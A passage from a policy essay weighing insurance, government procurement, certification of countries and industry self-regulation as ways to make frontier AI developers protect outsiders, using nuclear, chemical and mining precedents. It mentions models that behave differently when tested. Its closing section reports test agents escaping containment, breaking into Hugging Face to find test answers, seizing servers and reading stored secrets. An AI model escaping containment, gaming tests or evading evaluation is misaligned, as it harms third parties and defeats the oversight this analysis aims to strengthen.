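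An insurer that dominates its market, as ANI does, keeps the benefit of its own safety work because it doesn't have to worry that a rival will end up insuring the reactors it has made safer. Trout adds that this is most true under strict liability, where arguing over fault achieves little.

Moral hazard tends to outweigh any incentive for care when claims arrive long after the careless act. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to lawsuits decades later, too late for higher premiums to prevent the exposure. Moral hazard also tends to prevail when the charge doesn't depend on behaviour. The American fund for cleaning up oil spills is financed by a fixed tax per barrel, so careless and careful oil companies pay the same rate. Trout thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

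The table applies these conditions to frontier AI.

| | Insurers tend to make an effort | Moral hazard tends to win | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clients** | A few large companies | Many small ones | Favourable, since there are only a few developers |
| **Size of policy** | Over about $100 million | Small | Unfavourable so far |
| **Insurer** | A specialist or a mutual | A generalist competing on price | Specialist start-ups exist, but mostly serve businesses that use AI |
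| **Law** | Clear and strict liability | Negligence, with room to argue over blame | Unsettled |
| **Timing of claims** | Soon after the careless act | Decades later | Depends on the accident |
| **Pace of change** | Slow enough to learn from past losses | Fast | Very fast |

The market could change the second and third rows, and a legislature could change the fourth. The last row is the hardest to change. Trout thinks AI is easier to study than nuclear power was, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails, while nobody can safely test a reactor to destruction. This argument works well for everyday failures, but less well for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

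### What insurers will cover now

Until recently, most AI losses fell under policies that didn't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. Insurers dislike it because, as Trout notes, courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so an insurer may have to pay for a risk it never charged for. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and found a mixture of explicit cover, silent cover and exclusion.

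The table shows that existing policies can cover some AI accidents. Its information on coverage gaps comes mainly from a March 2026 paper by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, with MIT and the insurance start-up Testudo, as reported in the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

| Type of policy | AI loss it may cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology errors and omissions** | A client sues because an agent gave wrong information or put a bug in its code | Protects companies that supply technology, and not those that merely use it |
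| **General liability** | An AI system built into a physical product injures somebody | Insurers never designed it for failures of algorithms |
| **Cyber** | A criminal uses AI to trick an employee into giving up a password | Harm from what a model produces, such as false claims about a person or copied work |

Insurers are now closing off the silent cover. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, three large American insurers, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording would rule out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would include a product that has a little AI somewhere inside it. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately and wanted the option for later. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts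 standard wording for American insurers, brought out its own AI exclusions, as the law firm Fenwick describes. (It has no connection with the international standards body, also called ISO, behind the AI management certificate.)

A September 2026 paper by Gregory Allen at CSIS found that states had approved more than 80% of insurers' applications to exclude AI. Allen worries that insurers are in effect regulating AI by withdrawing coverage, which slows its use without making it safer. His goal differs somewhat from Weil's because he wants insurance to speed up adoption, but both goals depend on insurers staying in the market.

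Other companies, including Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla, Corgi, Embroker and Mayflower Specialty, sell separate AI liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Their limits run from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Cyber insurance began the same way. Insurers first found themselves paying for hacking under ordinary policies, then excluded it, and then sold separate cover for it.

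The new policies are useful to a firm whose chatbot gives a customer bad advice, but in the running example they would do almost nothing for outsiders. A $50 million policy would increase a developer's financial incentive to buy a safeguard that costs $50 million by at most $50,000 a year. Coverage of $500 million, the amount ANI provides for a nuclear site, would increase it by $500,000 a year.

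Frontier developers have ordinary business insurance, and the largest technology companies also insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they probably wouldn't cover a model shutting down a power grid. The policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single mistake. If the limit is $5 million per claim and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total, and the same clause would apply to a catastrophe. Trout reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced.

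No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm to outsiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers report their risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it moved away from the focus on liability in a bill Governor Newsom vetoed a year earlier. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

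### A risk with no history and no ceiling

An insurer asked to cover an AI catastrophe would have no past losses to learn from. Nuclear insurers managed without such data, and life insurers did too, to a degree, before COVID-19. The life insurers had included pandemics in their models and came through fairly well. Insurers that covered business interruption had not considered long lockdowns and lost heavily.

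Trout concludes that insurers can price a known danger even when they are very unsure how likely it is, but fail badly with dangers they haven't considered. Catastrophic AI risk is now well known, which counts in favour of covering it. But insurers don't always learn from warnings. Before September 2001 they included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, even after several attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, and they withdrew cover or raised prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Building projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without terrorism insurance, and the government had to bring insurers back.

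Those insurers left after a disaster, but insurers are already withdrawing from AI coverage before any disaster. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could therefore push more of them out when their scrutiny would be most useful.

Price is another obstacle. Nuclear cover costs a site with one reactor about 0.2% of the insured amount each year. Trout expects that insurers left to themselves would refuse to cover AI catastrophes, exclude much of the risk, or charge more than 10%, over 45 times the nuclear rate. Even an insurer that estimated the industry's average risk correctly, as the nuclear insurers did, would still have to tell whether a safeguard had made a particular developer safer. ANI can do this for reactors because its engineers inspect a few dozen sites with well-understood designs, and the government shuts down plants that fall too far below standard.

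The nuclear precedent is weakest for losses larger than insurers can bear. Congress capped what reactor owners owe and left the rest to a future Congress, so victims and taxpayers carry the risk. Critics call this a subsidy to nuclear power, while the industry says it couldn't build new reactors without it. An AI law modeled on the nuclear insurance system would get outsiders paid quickly after a moderate accident and put expert inspectors inside the developers. If it also copied the cap, developers would have no financial reason to make a $100 billion accident less likely to become a $1,000 billion one.

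## Can governments create the missing demand through purchasing and market access?

Taxpayers may end up paying for the worst nuclear accidents. After an AI catastrophe, any government would similarly pay for hospitals and rebuilding, and it would answer to the victims at the next election. Governments also buy AI, so they are customers with a reason to pay for outsiders' safety.

If a country's residents would bear a quarter of the $1,000 billion loss in the running example, the safeguard that cuts the yearly risk by 0.001 is worth $250 million a year to their government, five times what it costs. A government can also tax everyone it protects, whereas private customers can each leave the others to pay.

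The developer already gains $21 million a year from the $50 million safeguard, so the government only has to supply the remaining $29 million. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Suppose the developer in the example had a contract of that size, worth $100 million a year, and kept 20% of it as profit. If the government made the safeguard a condition of the contract, the developer would give up the $20 million profit rather than lose $29 million by complying. If the government paid another $10 million a year, complying would be profitable.

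### How a contract condition spreads

The US military is the world's largest single customer, with an annual budget of $916 billion. Tomei and colleagues argue that its requirements influence suppliers in other countries too, and they warn that the cost of complying can keep smaller companies out.

A company will apply a government contract's conditions to all its work when that is cheaper than running the business in two ways. For example, a developer that secures its computers against foreign spies to win a defence contract also secures every other model it trains on them. Rules about the developer's own conduct, such as how it contains models during testing, should therefore spread well beyond government contracts.

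Purchasing rules about the product may not spread to other customers at all, because a developer can easily sell different versions of the same software. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. In this case the government's version had fewer safeguards, but a developer could also give the government a safer version than it sells to everyone else.

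Contractors can also pass conditions down to their suppliers, as Home Depot's demands reached Chilean forests. That is harder when the supplier is much bigger than the contractor. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. A contract clause that the government drafted in March 2026 would require the company to certify that its AI provider complied with every provision. But the company buys from that provider under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate.

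### Defence secrets and air bags

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a direct precedent for governments requiring their suppliers to get certified. Before CMMC, the department required contractors with sensitive information to follow 110 security controls but largely relied on their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not apply the controls consistently. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110, and an outside consultant later put the true score at minus 142. The company agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's fraud claims.

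CMMC has three tiers, from basic protection to defence against advanced attackers, and many contractors need an outside assessor to confirm that they comply. Contractors still choose and pay their assessors, and the department estimated that a middle-tier assessment would cost a small company roughly $100,000. The department began writing CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and planned to make outside assessments common a year later, so it is too early to know whether certified contractors lose fewer secrets.

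Tomei and colleagues suggest CMMC as a model for buying AI. It would work particularly well against the theft of model weights, because a defence ministry, unlike ordinary customers, has its own reason to keep the weights from a foreign state. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received clearance to support classified projects.

The air bag is an older precedent with a clearer outcome. General Motors offered air bags in some cars in the 1970s and sold only about 10,000 of them. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's air bag. Ford later offered the air bag to the public. Chrysler had made one standard in its American-built cars by 1990, and a 1991 law required air bags in new cars. The federal road safety agency estimates that frontal air bags had saved more than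 50,000 lives by 2017.

The GSA's order deserves only part of the credit. In 1984 the Transportation Department had adopted a rule phasing in automatic protection for people in the front seats, so carmakers had to plan for air bags or automatic seat belts anyway. The order was also tiny, at 5,000 cars in a market of around ten million a year. It probably helped most by giving Ford a guaranteed buyer and everyone else some evidence from real roads.

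In one case the government was buying protection for its own secrets, and in the other for its own drivers. These precedents show that a public buyer can create demand for safety, but they are weaker evidence that it will do so to protect outsiders.

### What governments ask of AI sellers

The main American rule on government purchases of AI is M-25-22, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office that covers civilian agencies. Together with a companion memo, it requires tests before use, human oversight and other precautions for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits. These rules protect some people who never chose the system, but they don't cover what the developer does in its own laboratory.

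Under M-25-22, the GSA published a draft contract clause in March 2026. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, it would have prohibited foreign AI systems in GSA contracts. It would also have given the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting vendor terms, including safety policies. Companies objected to the short comment deadline, and the GSA extended it and left the clause out of its next update of standard terms, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

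The GSA proposed a softer version of the clause in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it drops the sweeping licence and gives contractors notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract for cause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists the clause's subjects as data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development.

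An executive order from the same month comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers may give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and federal testers may evaluate the models. Participation is voluntary, but Tillipman (2026) points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the government could require it through purchasing. An agency could refuse to buy a model that had skipped the evaluation.

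OpenAI has proposed something similar, a "procurement gate" within a broader federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the gate, like the plan's audits and tests for severe risks, depends on prerequisites that the plan never states. A purchasing officer can't check that a developer has passed an evaluation until there is an agreed standard for passing.

| Rule | What it asks | Does it cover catastrophic harm to outsiders? |
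|---|---|---|
| **US memo M-25-22 and its companion (2025)** | Tests and human oversight for high-impact uses by civilian agencies | No, it concerns people affected by an agency's decisions |
| **GSA draft clause (March 2026)** | American AI and a licence for any lawful purpose | No, and it would override vendors' safety policies |
| **GSA revised clause (June 2026)** | Protection of government data, among other duties | Not its main subject |
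| **US executive order (June 2026)** | Early government access before release | Partly, but taking part is voluntary |
| **EU model contract clauses (2025)** | Risk management, records and human oversight for high-risk systems | Mostly harm from the system the authority buys |
| **UK purchasing guidance (2025)** | Openness about AI use and sensible human control | No |

The European clauses are templates that public authorities can choose to use. British guidance is looser still, and much of it concerns bidders who use AI to write their tenders. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) argues that public buyers should turn principles such as oversight and accountability into requirements they can verify, which would make these rules easier to enforce. Defence purchases mostly follow separate rules, which are often unpublished. The EU's AI Act excludes systems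 sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that other countries have similar exemptions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power to oppose Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic's terms had always barred the department from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

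In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include such a provision. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them.

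Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military.

The courts have disagreed about the result. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process, though she accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority said that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic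 as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling was still in effect at that point. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full appeals court will probably take the case.

Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer argues that the military can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can choose and remove the officials who decide how to fight, but nobody elected Anthropic. However, the two restrictions protected people outside the contract, namely Americans under surveillance and civilians near an autonomous weapon. The government, as the buyer, wanted less protection for them than Anthropic did.

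The dispute was about how the customer could use a model, not how the developer contained it. The Pentagon could reject restrictions on use and still demand strict containment, which it has good reason to do because an escaped model could attack its networks. But rival developers had not insisted on the same limits, so the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, and a buyer with that much choice can push standards down as easily as up.

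### What purchasing can't reach

Government purchases are a small share of leading developers' sales. Anthropic's agreement would have brought in at most $100 million a year, about a thousandth of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue by July 2026. The federal share is larger than this one agreement suggests, because other agencies and contractors also buy AI, but a developer could probably survive without federal business.

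The government has far more leverage when it acts beyond its own purchases. Lin's order describes the measures against Anthropic as threatening to cripple the company, largely because they did much more than end a contract. The appeals court earlier took a milder view, referring to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

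A purchasing condition can cover a model that is still in testing, but only if the condition applies to the developer's whole operation and the developer has something else to sell to the government. A developer with no government customers would lose nothing by ignoring the condition.

Purchasing rules are harder to apply to openly released models, because anyone can download the weights and an agency may be able to run one without signing a contract with its developer. Some of the companies that release such models are Chinese, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes how frontier development in China has broadened to include Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. A ban on foreign systems like the one in the GSA's March draft might protect federal data, but it gives these companies no reason to be careful, because it would exclude them however careful they were.

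Local governments often get AI in ways that bypass purchasing rules. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) examined seven American cities and found that most of their AI arrived through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations or other cities' contracts rather than formal bidding. Many vendors also refused to cooperate when city employees tried to understand possible harms. In larger governments, purchasing rules often change more slowly than the technology, and agencies need staff who can test a system before they use it.

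### Closing a whole market

Governments can go further by barring uncertified developers from the market. Suppose the developer earns $1 billion a year in profit from one large country. To keep that profit, it would accept a safeguard costing up to about $1,021 million a year, counting the $21 million it already gains. Society's gain is $1,001 million, so the threat of exclusion is strong enough to secure almost any precaution worth having. Unlike an insurer's leverage, the strength of this threat doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay for a catastrophe.

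A regulator's control over market access also makes its mistakes more harmful. An insurer that demands a useless precaution may lose the client to a rival, but a regulator can impose one on everyone in the market. It can also approve precautions that are too lax, and its staff lose no money if it does.

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. But the Act does not generally require models to be independently certified before they enter the market, and developers can avoid its requirements by keeping a model out of Europe.

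Hadfield and Freedman suggest that countries could require verification by an IVO licensed anywhere in a trusted network. A country without its own AI experts could then rely on another country's. But if one member licensed a lax IVO, developers verified by it could enter every other member's market, so someone would also have to check the governments that issue the licences.

### Certifying countries

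*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) centres its proposal on that check. (Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft.) A new International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. To qualify, a country would need to adopt agreed minimum standards and show that it could enforce them on developers within its borders.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export important inputs to those countries, especially advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that failed to enforce them could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then become automatic, and governments would not need to muster the political will to punish another country each time.

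One version of the standards would have each country license three things:

- **Models** trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would report their plans before training, and regulators would control access to the finished model.
- **Companies** that train such models. A licence would depend on good security and a record of following the rules.
- **Data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

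This would cover the model that Trout describes, which escapes during testing before it has any customers. The developer would need a licence before training, and a data centre would need one before supplying the computing power. The rules would also cover openly released models trained by developers in certified countries, though nobody could recall the weights after release.

Trager and colleagues draw on aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Worldwide airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year countries agreed to found the international aviation body, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. The share of countries complying with the recommendations of the international body on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The compliance figures are better evidence for conditional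 market access, because they measure whether governments changed their rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell as a result.

For the scheme to work with AI, governments would need to agree on minimum standards. Customs officials can't inspect software the way they inspect a ship, and importers would have to know which models were used to design or run a product. That may be very hard once AI writes much of the world's code. The restrictions would probably also have to pass a World Trade Organization test of whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

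The powerful countries would be the hardest to bring in because they are rivals in AI, whereas in aviation they broadly want the same thing. Each might use inspections to learn the others' secrets. Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators would inspect their own countries' companies, so that less information would leave each country. Some standards would still be difficult to write without knowledge of the latest methods, and the researchers expect states to withhold some of that knowledge. Their proposal would also not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

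### Where the market stops driving

Market-driven certification is voluntary, and a useful test of this is whether a developer can refuse the certificate and keep its other customers. It can when a government sets conditions only on its own purchases. The government is then a customer, potentially an unusually large and public-spirited one.

Purchasing starts to resemble regulation when the contract governs how the developer treats everyone else. The developer can still decline the business, but the government is using its budget to do something that would otherwise need a law, without the debate and safeguards of lawmaking. That makes the method attractive when Congress can't pass an AI bill, but also dangerous. The ban on Anthropic's business with defence contractors went further, because it used the government's customers and suppliers to punish a refusal. Lin found that the ban exceeded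 what the statute allowed.

Once a law bars uncertified developers from the whole market, customers no longer create the demand for certification. Private assessors may still do the inspections, but they are carrying out regulation. This means the law, rather than the market, solves the problem of protecting outsiders.

Trager and colleagues' scheme would keep something like a market between countries. No state would have to join, just as no sawmill had to seek a forest certificate, but states that stayed out would lose trade. Home Depot could manage without any one sawmill, but the trading club would be much weaker if either the United States or China, where most of the leading developers work, stayed out.

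## Does fear of damage to the whole industry's reputation make developers careful?

Shutting a careless developer out of a market requires a willing government, but developers might restrain one another without any law, because a catastrophe at one company could ruin business for all of them. Nuclear accidents have caused this kind of wider damage. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its other reactors for several years, including those of companies that had no part in the accident. According to Trout, major nuclear accidents also contributed to successful campaigns against nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland.

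Reputational spillover is the damage that one firm's accident does to the reputation of its whole industry. If AI developers expect such spillover, each has a selfish reason to want its rivals inspected, even though the people most at risk are not their customers.

### What a rival's safety is worth

In the running example, a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe by 0.001. Suppose the catastrophe would wipe out a developer worth $300 billion, and the backlash would cost each of its four rivals $50 billion.

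| Whose losses count | What the catastrophe costs them | What the safeguard is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer alone** | $300 billion | $300 million |
| **Each rival** | $50 billion | $50 million |
| **All five companies** | $500 billion | $500 million |
| **Society** | About $1,000 billion | About $1,000 million |

If the safeguard costs $400 million a year, the developer won't buy it alone. Its four rivals could cover the missing $100 million by paying $25 million each, and all of them would come out ahead. But each rival does better if the other three pay, since it gets the same protection for free. This free-rider problem also affects the developer's own choices, because a company that cuts corners keeps the whole saving and passes part of the risk to its competitors. Trout adds that customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than a single product, so a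 careless company also benefits from the reputation that careful ones earned.

Even if the five companies completely solved the free-rider problem in this example, together they would still refuse a $600 million safeguard worth $1,000 million to society.

The backlash from an accident might fall on only one company. If customers blame that company and not AI in general, they may switch to its competitors, who then gain from the accident. Competitors have a reason to police each other only when the public judges them as a group.

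Fear for the industry's reputation also does little to prevent honest mistakes. Trout describes an idealistic founder who wants to help humanity, wrongly believes that a powerful new system is safe, and releases it over the objections of the few outsiders who know about it. This mistake becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of misjudging its own system, the chance that at least one does is 23%, and with ten developers it is 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers could reduce the risk by showing each other their evidence before a release, but that requires a good deal of trust between competitors.

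### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators came closer than most industries to solving both problems. In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the public and regulatory backlash hurt the profits of operators across the country. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They had come to see themselves as hostages of each other, and the political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1996 history of the change *Hostages of Each Other*.

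INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers and managers on loan from other plants, who watch the staff at work for a couple of weeks and then score the plant from 1 to 5. INPO gives the report to the company and doesn't publish it, but the chief executives learn each other's scores at a yearly meeting. A poor score embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion probably matters most to them. The other executives are also annoyed, because a badly run plant threatens their own plants.

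Operators also have a financial reason to take INPO seriously. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which pays for damage to their own plants. A company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's findings affect the premium. This rule does much to solve the free-rider problem, because an operator can't easily stay out of INPO and still enjoy the benefits. NEIL doesn't insure people living near the plants, but a meltdown that harmed them would also destroy the reactor, so an insurer trying to avoid paying for reactors protects them too.

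Peer pressure sometimes failed, and then INPO needed the government. Trout cites a case in which INPO got a nuclear company's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damning information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. In 1987 the commission had ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. Trout also reports that Rees and the legal scholar Neil Gunningham think a constant threat of stricter regulation keeps the industry policing itself.

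INPO's results look good. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Some of that improvement came from new federal rules, and some from the operators' interest in selling electricity, since a reactor that shuts down earns nothing. American reactors' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO was therefore asking its members to do something that also made them money. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that over several years acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, and neither INPO nor the federal regulator had caught it.

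Conditions were also unusually favourable because most utilities at the time were regional monopolies, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would help take its customers. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling and noted that oil companies guard their technology much more closely. AI developers compete harder than utilities or oil companies, and their methods are among their most valuable property.

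### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The next year, Canadian chemical companies started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. The association's members had to sign up to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents, and talking to people who lived near their plants. For more than a decade, members reported their own progress, with no outside inspectors and no explicit penalty for falling behind.

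Bhopal also led to a 1986 US law that made plants report the toxic chemicals they release, which let researchers compare the programme's members with other companies. King and Lenox (2000) did this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using data on about 3,600 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business and weighted the chemicals by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can use membership to hide poor performance.

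That comparison may mislead, because a company that joins expecting trouble with its emissions may have a worse record later because of that trouble, not the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem by studying 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted whether a plant's owner would join from the characteristics of the owner's other plants, which shouldn't directly affect pollution at that plant. Plants in the programme released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by roughly four years.

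By contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, may kill its workers and gets into the newspapers, while most neighbours never notice somewhat higher emissions. The programme seems to have helped where the company already had a lot to lose. This is encouraging about AI catastrophes, which would also be highly visible. But at around four accidents a year for every 100 plants, managers could see that their precautions were working, and nobody will get that kind of feedback on AI catastrophes.

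Responsible Care also gave the chemical industry the protection it wanted for its reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the industry created the programme. Investors felt reassured during years when members' pollution was worse than that of similar plants. An industry that fears for its reputation can reduce the danger to the public or, often more cheaply, persuade the public that one company's accident says little about the rest.

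In the 2000s the American association began requiring members to have their management systems certified by independent auditors, who visit headquarters and a sample of plants. This addressed the most obvious weakness King and Lenox had identified, though companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Both pollution studies end before the change took effect, so they can't show how well the programme works with outside checks.

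### Investors who own every mine

Mining companies had a warning before the dam collapse at Brumadinho in 2019. In 2015 another Brazilian dam holding mine waste, part-owned by the same company, Vale, collapsed and killed 19 people. The industry's leading association responded with stricter guidance for its members. The Brumadinho dam collapsed just over three years later, and Vale lost about a quarter of its market value on the first day of trading afterward.

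The push for a tougher standard came from shareholders. The Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds led a group of investors that asked more than 700 mining and energy companies to disclose every dam they had. Investors, the United Nations Environment Programme and the mining association then jointly convened the work on the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, published in August 2020. Among other things, it requires companies to name an executive accountable for the dams, bring in independent reviewers and publish information about the risks. The association's members promised to meet it by August 2023 at their most dangerous sites and by August 2025 elsewhere.

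A large pension fund holds shares in most of the big mining companies. When a dam collapses at one of them and the others' shares fall too, the fund loses on all of them. So it takes into account the spillover that each company's managers ignore, and it can't gain by shifting losses from one company to the others. This is probably the neatest answer to the free-rider problem that any of these industries has found. The fund still doesn't count villagers' losses, except where they become losses for shareholders.

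Dams collapse too rarely for anyone to know yet whether the standard has saved lives, and an institute to oversee the auditing opened only in 2025. AI already has owners who could demand a common standard, because the same large funds own shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Alphabet also holds a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds one in OpenAI.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face breach

An AI accident has now harmed outsiders but not customers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them with fewer safeguards than the models it sells, on computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model that the company had never meant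 to release, so no customer could have refused to buy it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service that OpenAI didn't name. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform, but the company advised its users, who had even less to do with OpenAI's test than it did, to replace their access credentials.

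OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. However, agents gained administrator access to part of its research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. A developer that can't contain its models therefore endangers itself, so it has a private reason to improve containment, apart from reputation.

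The largest visible consequence for OpenAI was delay. It held up training runs, paused some work on models and postponed the release of Astra, its next flagship. Customers did not hold the delay against OpenAI for long, at least judging by one set of rankings. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis placed the latest version of Astra second among all models in its rankings, which mainly measure capability.

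OpenAI is privately held, so it doesn't have to publish accounts that would show whether any customers left, but its fundraising offers some evidence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported for Axios that by late September the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", so the breach may have made its owners wait longer for a public offering. The breach did little visible harm to OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

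Both valuations might have been higher without the breach. But the pattern fits the British study of financial penalties, in which companies' reputations did not suffer when their victims were outsiders.

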